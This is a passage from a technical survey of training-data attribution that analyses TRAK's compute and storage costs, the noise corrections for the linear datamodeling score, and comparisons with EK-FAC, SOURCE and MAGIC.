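On QNLI, a single TRAK gradient pass takes six times as long as all 20 training passes together. Training is faster because it needs only the sum of the gradients over each batch, which a GPU can compute without forming the individual gradients. TRAK computes each example's gradient separately and then compresses it. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, so compressing one gradient to 4,000 coordinates with a full random matrix takes about 440 billion multiplications.

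Gradients also took most of the computation in *DsDm* (2024), which used TRAK to choose training data for language models. Computing projected gradients for four models took about 73% of the total, while training took about 7% per model, so a gradient pass took about two and a half times as much computation as a training run. This estimate assumes that projecting a gradient takes almost no computation compared with computing it, which seems at odds with the calculation for BERT. Text length may explain part of the difference, since longer texts increase the computation needed for the gradient but not for the projection.

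According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing to attribute a model's predictions often takes more compute than fine-tuning the model. The paper proposes saving compressed versions of the gradients that training already computes. TRAK could not simply adopt this method because it requires every gradient at the model's final parameters. The saved gradients come from different points in training and cover only the random half of the data that the model trained on.

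### How much time checkpoints save

Taking several checkpoints from each run reduces training time but not gradient time, because gradients must be computed separately for every checkpoint. With 100 separate runs on CIFAR-10, training takes 50 minutes in total and computing the gradients takes another 50. With five runs of 20 checkpoints each, training takes 2.5 minutes in total, but computing the gradients still takes 50.

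| Setting | 100 runs, 1 checkpoint each | 5 runs, 20 checkpoints each | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 minutes | 52.5 minutes | 48% |
| ImageNet | 2,920 minutes | 1,258 minutes | 57% |
| QNLI | 6,400 minutes | 5,564 minutes | 13% |

In all three settings, using five runs instead of 100 separate ones cuts training by 95%, but it reduces total time by much less. On QNLI, using 87 separate runs instead of 100 would save as much time.

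On CIFAR-10, producing and processing 100 checkpoints from five training runs takes 52.5 minutes, about as long as training and processing 52 separate models. Those checkpoints were worth an estimated 50 to 67 independent models, so the two options are about equally good. Taking ten checkpoints from each of ten runs is a better choice, since it takes 55 minutes and the checkpoints were worth an estimated 85 to 92 independent models.

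These times assume k = 20,000, as in the timing comparison, but the checkpoint experiment used k = 4,000. Compressing to fewer coordinates should take less time, which would favour checkpoints over separate models. If it cut each gradient pass to 0.2 minutes, for instance, the five runs of 20 checkpoints would take 22.5 minutes. Only 32 separate models could be trained and processed in that time, and checkpoints would be clearly better even with just five runs.

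Gradient time also reduces the benefit of stopping runs early. At these speeds, 100 CIFAR-10 runs of 15 epochs would take 80 minutes. In the same time, 80 complete runs could be done, and they should be about as accurate.

### Storage

To score test examples that arrive later, TRAK has to keep the compressed gradients of all training examples for every model. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 20,000 numbers per model, or 4 GB at four bytes each, so 20 models take up 80 GB. The 100 ImageNet models take up nearly 8 terabytes, while ten QNLI models take up only 8 GB because each gradient is compressed to 4,000 numbers. The gradients for a checkpoint take up as much space as those for a separate model, so using checkpoints saves no storage. Storing each number in two bytes would halve these figures.

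A user who knows all the test examples in advance can avoid most of this storage. After processing each model, the user adds its kernel values and Q values to running totals and deletes its gradients. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the totals take up about 2 GB regardless of the number of models.

*LoRIF* (2026) reduces storage by compressing each training gradient a second time. Random projection first shrinks each layer's gradient matrix to a smaller one, such as 64 by 64. LoRIF can then store one column and one row whose product approximates the smaller matrix, which takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Attribution scores remained meaningful even at this strongest compression. Enlarging the projected matrix improved accuracy more than storing several columns and rows. Going from 64 by 64 to 128 by 128 quadruples the number of coordinates but only doubles the storage.

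Attribution methods for diffusion models can also save space by averaging gradients. These gradients depend on how much noise the image contains, so methods such as D-TRAK compute them at many noise levels and store only the average. Storage therefore does not grow with the number of levels, although computing time does. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that preparing the stored data for DAS, a related method, took between 12.3 and 38.1 hours on one H100, a newer GPU than the A100, and that the data filled 3.3 to 7.8 GB. TRAK cannot average its compressed gradients over models in the same way, because each model has its own random projection and the coordinates for one model do not correspond to those for another.

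### New test examples

Once the training gradients are stored, a new test example needs one gradient per model and one multiplication by each model's stored matrix. *DsDm* describes computing (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ once and saving it for this purpose. Based on the QNLI times, one gradient takes about 66 milliseconds, so a new question needs about 0.7 seconds of gradient computation with ten models. On CIFAR-10, the 20 gradients together take about 12 milliseconds. Reading 80 GB from disk would take far longer, so it makes sense to process many test examples together.

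Datamodels can also handle a new test example without further training, but only if the user has kept all the models. For QNLI, the user would have to store 20,000 copies of BERT, which would take up almost 9 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

### Measuring the accuracy

Checking TRAK's accuracy can take longer than computing its scores. At the training times above, the 500 retrainings of a standard LDS evaluation take about four hours for CIFAR-10, three days for QNLI and six days for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 evaluation takes 12 times as long as the 20-model TRAK ensemble in the cost table, and the ImageNet evaluation takes three times as long as the 100-model ensemble.

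This retraining is needed only once for each dataset and training procedure, because the same retrained models can be used to test any number of attribution methods and ensemble sizes. Vary and colleagues can reproduce the standard LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings, and they have published the outputs of their retrained models. A user working with the same CIFAR-10, QNLI or WikiText-2 set-up can therefore measure the LDS without retraining any models.

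The corrections that Vary and colleagues derive require the randomness in the attribution scores to be independent of the randomness in the retrained outputs. Using some of the 500 evaluation models for TRAK as well would save time, since both tasks need models trained on random halves of the data, but it would violate this requirement.

### Another run or another checkpoint?

A user with a fixed amount of computing time has to decide how many checkpoints to take from each run. Let T be that number, and let r again be the correlation between checkpoint errors within a run. Each run takes

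training time + T × gradient time

and counts as T / (1 + (T − 1)r) independent models. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the time per independent model, which is lowest at

T = √( (training time / gradient time) × (1 − r) / r )

Using more checkpoints per run is worthwhile when training is slow compared with computing the gradients, or when checkpoints from the same run differ a lot. The formula applies only to the later part of a run, where the checkpoints are about equally good.

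On CIFAR-10, training and computing gradients take half a minute each, and the higher of the earlier estimates of r is about 0.05. With these values, the formula gives T ≈ 4.4. The next table shows what a user could do with 60 minutes if c is 39, the value fitted to CIFAR-2.

| Checkpoints per run | Runs | Equivalent independent models | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 78% |
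| 2 | 40 | 76 | 81% |
| 4 | 24 | 83 | 83% |
| 9 | 12 | 77 | 81% |
| 19 | 6 | 60 | 78% |

Using anywhere from two to nine checkpoints comes within two percentage points of the best result. Taking 19 checkpoints from each of six runs is no better than training 60 models and using only the final checkpoint of each.

For a user who currently takes one checkpoint per run, a simpler condition tells whether to add a second. Two checkpoints per run are better than one if

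r < training time / (training time + 2 × gradient time)

The limit on the correlation between checkpoints is 0.43 for ImageNet, 0.33 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for QNLI. Even the correlation of about 0.28 estimated for the small MNIST network would be below the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 limits. On QNLI, a second checkpoint would have to be almost independent of the first, which is unlikely for a fine-tuned model that changes little between checkpoints, so another run is a better use of the time.

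The calculation changes if checkpoints from earlier runs are already on disk. Suppose a user has five finished CIFAR-10 runs, has processed only their final checkpoints, and has five minutes left. In that time, the user could train and process five more models, for a total of ten, or process two more checkpoints from each existing run, for the equivalent of almost 14 models if r is 0.05.

Neither rule includes the noise ratio c, because the option worth the most independent models gives the highest LDS whatever the value of c. But c does determine how much the user gains from more time. With four checkpoints per run, doubling the time from 60 to 120 minutes would raise the share of the ceiling from 83% to 90% if c is 39, but only from 93% to 96% if c is 13, the value fitted to QNLI.

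A user can estimate all the inputs before committing to a large ensemble. They can measure the training time from two training runs and roughly estimate c and r from two late checkpoints of each run. They can predict the gradient time by processing a thousand examples, since *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that the compute gradient methods need grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents.

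## Why agreement with retraining stays limited even with many models

With 100 models, TRAK reaches an LDS of 0.589 on QNLI, 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.188 on ImageNet. These values stay below 1 for three reasons. Chance differences between TRAK's models add noise to the attribution scores, which averaging over more models reduces. The retrained outputs used as the benchmark are also noisy, and a larger TRAK ensemble can't reduce that noise. Finally, TRAK makes systematic errors that recur in every model, so averaging doesn't remove them.

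### Noise in the retrained outputs

Noise in the retrained outputs lowers the LDS in the same way as noise in the attribution scores. If R models train on the same subset S with different seeds, their average output on a test example is F(S), the long-run average, plus a chance error. Write Var(ε) for the variance of that error with a single retraining. Across subsets, the averaged outputs then have the variance

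Var(F) + Var(ε) / R

As long as TRAK's models use different seeds from the retrained ones, the covariance between predictions and outputs stays the same, and only the standard deviation of the outputs grows. The result has the same form as the growth formula, with the retraining noise ratio λ in place of c and R in place of M:

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = Var(ε) / Var(F)

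The two kinds of noise affect different sides of the correlation, so their factors multiply.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for each test example in three settings. The table gives their medians and the factors that follow from them.

| Setting | Median λ | Factor with 1 retraining | With 5 | With 20 | Retrainings needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 32 |
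| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the seed typically changes the output more than training on a different random half of the data does. The two language models vary less between seeds, as one would expect of fine-tuned models.

Even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 with the usual five retrainings per subset, which makes comparisons between datasets misleading. TRAK scores 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI, but dividing these by the scores a perfect method would get, 0.77 and 0.98, gives about 0.54 and 0.60. About two thirds of the difference therefore comes from the benchmark. These figures are approximate because λ varies between test examples and a median can't capture that. Within one dataset, retraining noise lowers all methods' scores by about the same factor,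 so it doesn't change their order if everyone uses the same number of retrainings.

The ratio λ also depends on how much data the subsets leave out. If the effects of training examples add up, the variance due to the choice of subset is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data in each subset. This variance is about 25 times smaller for subsets that lack 1% of the data than for half-size subsets, while the variance between seeds is probably similar. On CIFAR-10, λ would rise to about 87, and the correlation would be multiplied by 0.23 with five retrainings per subset. With only one image missing, λ would exceed 40,000, and the factor would be about 0.05 even with 100 retrainings per subset. This could explain why Bae and colleagues saw every method's correlations drop sharply when they removed a single training example.

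### Correcting the LDS for noise and for few subsets

Retraining more times on each subset reduces benchmark noise, but it leaves fewer subsets when the total number of retrainings is fixed. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it.

1. For each subset, compute the variance of the outputs across its R retrainings. The average over subsets estimates Var(ε).
2. Compute the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets and subtract Var(ε)/R. The result estimates Var(F).
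3. Divide the covariance between predictions and averaged outputs by the standard deviation of the predictions and by the square root of the estimated Var(F).

For example, suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the outputs. If Var(ε) is 3.43 and R is 2, the averaged outputs might have a variance of 2.715. The uncorrected correlation is then 0.5/√2.715, or about 0.30. Subtracting the noise variance, 3.43/2, leaves a variance of 1, so the noise-free correlation is 0.5.

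The method needs at least two retrainings per subset, because the effect of the seed can't be measured from one output. On CIFAR-10, two retrainings with the correction gave a less biased result than a plain average over 20. According to the error bounds that Vary and colleagues prove, halving the error takes about four times as many retrainings with the correction, and about eight times as many with plain averaging, even with the best split between subsets and seeds.

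As a safeguard for very noisy test examples, the estimate of Var(F) in the experiments can't fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction at most doubles a correlation. With two retrainings per subset, the correction therefore removes only part of the noise's effect for test examples whose λ is above 6.

Most published LDS results include the noise from using five retrainings per subset, so a corrected LDS is not directly comparable with them. A user can add this noise back by dividing the corrected correlation by √(1 + λ/5). Reproducing the five-retraining LDS this way took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings than measuring it directly. Using two retrainings per subset instead of five, with the same number of subsets, would alone reduce the number of retrainings by a factor of 2.5.

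Using few subsets causes a different error. It makes the LDS less certain and also lowers it on average. With m subsets, the expected difference from the true rank correlation is

3 × (Kendall's correlation − Spearman's correlation) / (m + 1)

Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of subsets that are in the same order in both lists, minus the share in opposite orders. It is usually closer to zero than Spearman's. For example, if predictions and outputs are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.4, Kendall's correlation is 0.26 and Spearman's 0.38. In this example, the LDS is too low by an average of 0.07 with four subsets, 0.011 with 32 and 0.004 with 100.

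Averaging over 2,000 test images removes much of the random error but none of this bias. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

corrected LDS = ((m + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall) / (m − 2)

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction gave as accurate an LDS for TRAK as 96 subsets without it. With four subsets, the typical error was 3.2% relative to the result for 300 subsets. The correction works for averages over many test examples but gives little information about any one of them. In the first section's toy example with four subsets, it would raise the score from 0.8 to 1.0 even though the method ranked two subsets in the wrong order.

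In the standard evaluation with 100 subsets, the bias is about 1% of the score, so it accounts for almost none of the gap between TRAK and perfect agreement.

### What remains without the noise

Removing both kinds of noise from TRAK's results gives a rough estimate of its systematic error. The ceiling of 0.62 fitted to QNLI earlier is still affected by benchmark noise, because Park and colleagues measured the LDS against five retrainings. The next table divides out the two factors in turn. The value of c is unknown for CIFAR-10, so the last column uses the range from 20 to 49 assumed earlier.

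| Setting | LDS with 100 models | Without benchmark noise | Also without attribution noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.54 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| QNLI | 0.589 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

With unlimited models and retrainings, TRAK would thus reach an LDS of about 0.6 in both settings. At that correlation, its predictions account for only about two fifths of the variation in average outputs between subsets. Nearly all of the gap at 100 models is systematic on QNLI, but benchmark noise causes a considerable part of it on CIFAR-10.

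### Where the systematic error comes from

TRAK's formula describes a logistic regression at its optimum, with the network's final gradients as fixed inputs. Training a network on half the data can give it quite different parameters, where the linear approximation may no longer hold. The formula also cannot represent changes in the features the network learns. For example, a network might learn to recognise snow early in training from a few hundred snow scenes. By the end, it would classify these images confidently, so TRAK would give them low Q values. But a network trained without them might never learn to recognise snow, which would affect its output on many other images.

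The poor results with early checkpoints show that gradients change a great deal during training. But these results don't measure how much using only the final gradients lowers TRAK's LDS, so any estimate of that loss is a conjecture.

There is firmer evidence that stopping training before the optimum matters. An influence function estimates how far the optimum moves when a training example is removed. In a direction where the loss has curvature σ, the estimate is proportional to 1/σ. SOURCE instead uses (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and K = 100 steps, both expressions are about 1 when σ is 1. When σ is 0.001, the first is 1,000 and the second is about 10. The influence function's estimate is then about 100 times too large, because 100 steps of training make little progress in such a flat direction.

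TRAK's factor (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ also magnifies directions with little variation, so TRAK probably makes a similar error unless the compression suppresses it. Bae and colleagues show that SOURCE's expression behaves much like ridge regularisation with the constant 1/(ηK). This may be one reason the strength of regularisation affects the LDS so much.

In a test of early stopping, networks were trained for only three epochs on data with some corrupted labels or target values. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on these networks, although they had done better on fully trained ones. SOURCE with one training run usually did better than the other methods with ten. The networks in TRAK's usual settings train for longer, so the error from stopping early is probably smaller for them.

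TRAK also does not account for mini-batches (the small groups of examples used at each training step), momentum or the learning-rate schedule. Momentum carries part of each step into later steps, which increases the total effect of each gradient. With a momentum of 0.9, the effective learning rate is ten times the stated one, and SOURCE includes this factor. An example's position in the training order matters less for the LDS than for a single run, because averaging over seeds also averages over training orders.

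Compressing the gradients causes random and systematic errors, and averaging over models reduces only the random ones. The systematic error remains because kernel values computed from compressed gradients generally differ from those of the full gradients, even when averaged over many projections. This error does not necessarily lower the LDS. On CIFAR-2, the LDS fell when the projection dimension k became too large, even though a larger k means less compression.

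The last source of error affects every method that adds up scores. In the earlier example of two copies of an image, the output is 1 if the training subset contains at least one copy and 0 otherwise. The best additive prediction gives each copy a score of 0.5. Across random halves of the data, these predictions have a variance of 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for the outputs, so the correlation between them is √(0.125/0.1875) ≈ 0.82. If a model's output consisted of many such pairs, no list of scores could achieve a correlation above 0.82. Park and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods implicitly assume additivity, because they treat the output as a linear function of the weights of the training examples. It is unknown how much this assumption lowers the correlation in real networks at half-size subsets.

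### ImageNet

The evidence is weakest for ImageNet, where TRAK's score is lowest. Park and colleagues report only one ensemble size for it, 100 models, which is too few sizes to fit the growth formula, and Vary and colleagues did not estimate λ for it. If c were 39 and λ 3.43, as on the two smaller image datasets, removing all noise would raise the LDS from 0.188 to only 0.29. Benchmark noise alone could explain the score only if λ were about 136, or 40 times its value on CIFAR-10.

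One conjecture is that compression limits agreement. TRAK used 15,000 coordinates for about 1.3 million ImageNet images, which is just over 1% of the number of training examples, compared with 40% for CIFAR-10 and 8% for QNLI. Another is that soft-thresholding removed real effects by keeping only 1,000 scores per test image.

Datamodels reached an LDS of 0.1445 on ImageNet, using only 30,000 training runs to estimate 1.3 million weights. More runs could improve this low score, so it does not show that the task is impossible for additive methods.

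Separating the causes might not require any new training. The standard evaluation already includes five retrainings of every subset, which is enough to estimate λ. Splitting the 100 TRAK models into groups and comparing the groups' predictions would give an estimate of c. If the LDS stayed low after correcting for both, the remaining error would have to be systematic, and the next step would be to vary k and the soft-thresholding cut-off.

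### EK-FAC and SOURCE with equal numbers of models

Comparing TRAK with other methods helps show which of its approximations matter. Influence functions need the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss for every pair of parameters. For one 512 by 512 layer, this matrix would have almost 70 billion entries. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For the same 512 by 512 layer, these two matrices have about 524,000 entries together. TRAK keeps the interactions between layers but compresses all gradients to k coordinates.

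The number of models can change which method looks better. Bae and colleagues compared the methods with one model and with ten. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the larger number raised TRAK's LDS from 0.08 to 0.26, but TracIn's only from 0.20 to 0.21. By the growth formula, TracIn has very little attribution noise but a low ceiling.

The rise for TRAK is slightly larger than the formula's maximum factor of √10. Rounding could explain this, since the first value is only 0.08. The two values also differ in more than M, because Bae and colleagues trained TRAK's ten models on random halves of the data, as Park and colleagues do, but used models trained on all the data for the other methods.

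With ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it was still better at finding images whose removal made retrained models misclassify a test image. This suggests that following the course of training helps. But the ten SOURCE runs used 60 checkpoints in total, compared with ten for TRAK. At equal computing time, TRAK could have averaged over more models or checkpoints.

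Results for the same method can also differ widely between papers. Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 and WikiText-2, close to the 0.468 published for the same set-up. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report 0.257 for the same method, model and type of text in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. Vary and colleagues averaged scores over ten models and compared them with averages over five retrainings, while Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with different settings and apparently used one model. Neither value is comparable with the 0.169 that Zhang and colleagues found for TRAK with five GPT-2 models, because the training, compression and benchmark all differ.

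### MAGIC and the fixed seed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, replaced the approximations of earlier methods with an exact calculation. They give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is normal, and a weight of 0 removes the example. They then fix the seed, so the output f on a test example depends only on the weights. The derivative of f with respect to them is the metagradient. MAGIC predicts the output without a set of examples as

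f(all weights 1) − sum of ∂f/∂wᵢ over the removed examples

To compute the metagradient, MAGIC first trains the model as usual. It then goes through the training steps in reverse and adds up how much each example contributed at each step. It stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, retrained with the same seed and predicted the loss on 50 test images. Their method, MAGIC, had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than random guessing.

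Quirke and colleagues repeated the experiment on WikiText with their own implementation, using 400 retrained models and 50 test passages.

| Method | LDS on GPT-2 and WikiText | How it treats training |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | follows every step exactly |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | approximates training in a few segments |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | uses only the final model |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | uses only the final model, with compressed gradients |

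A score of 0.983 would hardly be possible if every retraining had its own seed. With one retraining per subset and the λ of 0.39 that Vary and colleagues found for half-size subsets of WikiText-2, even a perfect method could score at most about 0.85. Quirke and colleagues did not include TRAK in this test. TrackStar is the nearest substitute, but it processes gradients differently and compressed them only once for each part of the network, to 1,024 numbers.

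TRAK's results in these experiments are not comparable with its usual ones. The 0.25 on CIFAR-10 is for predicting the loss of one particular training run after removing 1% of the data, while the 0.413 is for predicting log-odds averaged over five runs after removing half. Ilyas and Engstrom also don't state M or k for TRAK. If they used few models, some of the gap between TRAK and MAGIC is attribution noise that a larger ensemble would remove.

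Still, the fixed-seed tests help separate the causes of a low LDS. They contain no benchmark noise, because retraining on the same subset always gives the same output. MAGIC also has no attribution noise, because its calculation is exact for the given run. The only remaining error comes from treating the output as a linear function of the weights, and this error is very small when 1% of the data is missing. Additivity therefore can't be what limits TRAK when only a little data is missing.

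MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. They attribute this to curvature: the output no longer changes in proportion to the weights. The decline doesn't establish a limit for all additive predictors, because MAGIC uses the slope at the full training set. A datamodel is fit directly to half-size subsets and might predict those better.

MAGIC requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the weights do not change the metagradient abruptly, so researchers have to modify many standard procedures before using it. A simple workaround is to treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't measure the effect of data used in those steps.

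Each test example also needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as long as training a model. Ilyas and Engstrom give a time of 15 minutes for CIFAR-10, so attributing 2,000 test images would take about three weeks. TRAK with 100 models would take less than two hours for all of them, based on the timings in the previous section. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this by trying to recover the metagradients of many test examples together.

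### The average model or the model in use

Critics can object that a user who wants to know why a model made a mistake usually has one particular model in mind, while TRAK's scores describe the average of all models that the training procedure could produce. If removing a training image would lower an output by 2 in the user's model and by 0 in a model trained with another seed, the average drop of 1 is wrong for both models.

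Defenders of averaging can reply that differences between seeds have no cause in the data. Any prediction based only on the training subset has an expected squared error of

(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across seeds

A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second, which Ilyas and Engstrom call irreducible. If the seed is unknown, the average output is the best possible prediction.

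MAGIC shows that this reply does not apply to a model someone has already trained. That model's seed is known, so the second term is zero, and the LDS of 0.96 shows that the effects of training data in a single run are predictable. Training data still can't explain why two models trained on the same examples with different seeds disagree. But there is a definite answer to how the user's model would have turned out without a certain image, and that answer can differ from the average.

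It is unclear how much average effects usually differ from the effects in a particular run, because TRAK's low score in the fixed-seed test reflects both that difference and TRAK's other errors. A direct test would compute metagradients for many seeds, average them and use the result to predict the outputs of a single run. A high correlation between the predicted and actual outputs would mean that average effects are a good guide to individual models. Ilyas and Engstrom do not report such a test, but they point out that averaging a near-perfect single-model method over seeds would give a near-perfect method for the average model. The reverse isn't possible, because the average doesn't contain the effects peculiar to each run.

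The same distinction affects what TRAK should average over. Averaging over new random projections of the user's own model reduces compression noise, and the scores still describe that model. Averaging over models trained with other seeds reduces more of the noise but also moves the scores towards the average across seeds. In the MNIST experiments of Deng and colleagues, repeated projections of one model improved the LDS, but that LDS measured agreement with average outputs, so it does not show how well the scores would predict changes in that one model.

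Average effects are the right target for someone who plans to remove data and retrain, since the next run will normally have a new seed. Explaining a past mistake requires estimating effects on the particular model that made it, which takes records of the original training run. Quirke and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to their own fine-tuning.

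Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on text about biosecurity and other subjects. They used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) that had helped the model most on a biosecurity test, then retrained without them. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing 10% of tokens at random. This confirms that MAGIC found influential text in a fairly large model. Removing the most influential tokens is a less demanding check than the LDS, which also requires predictions for random subsets.
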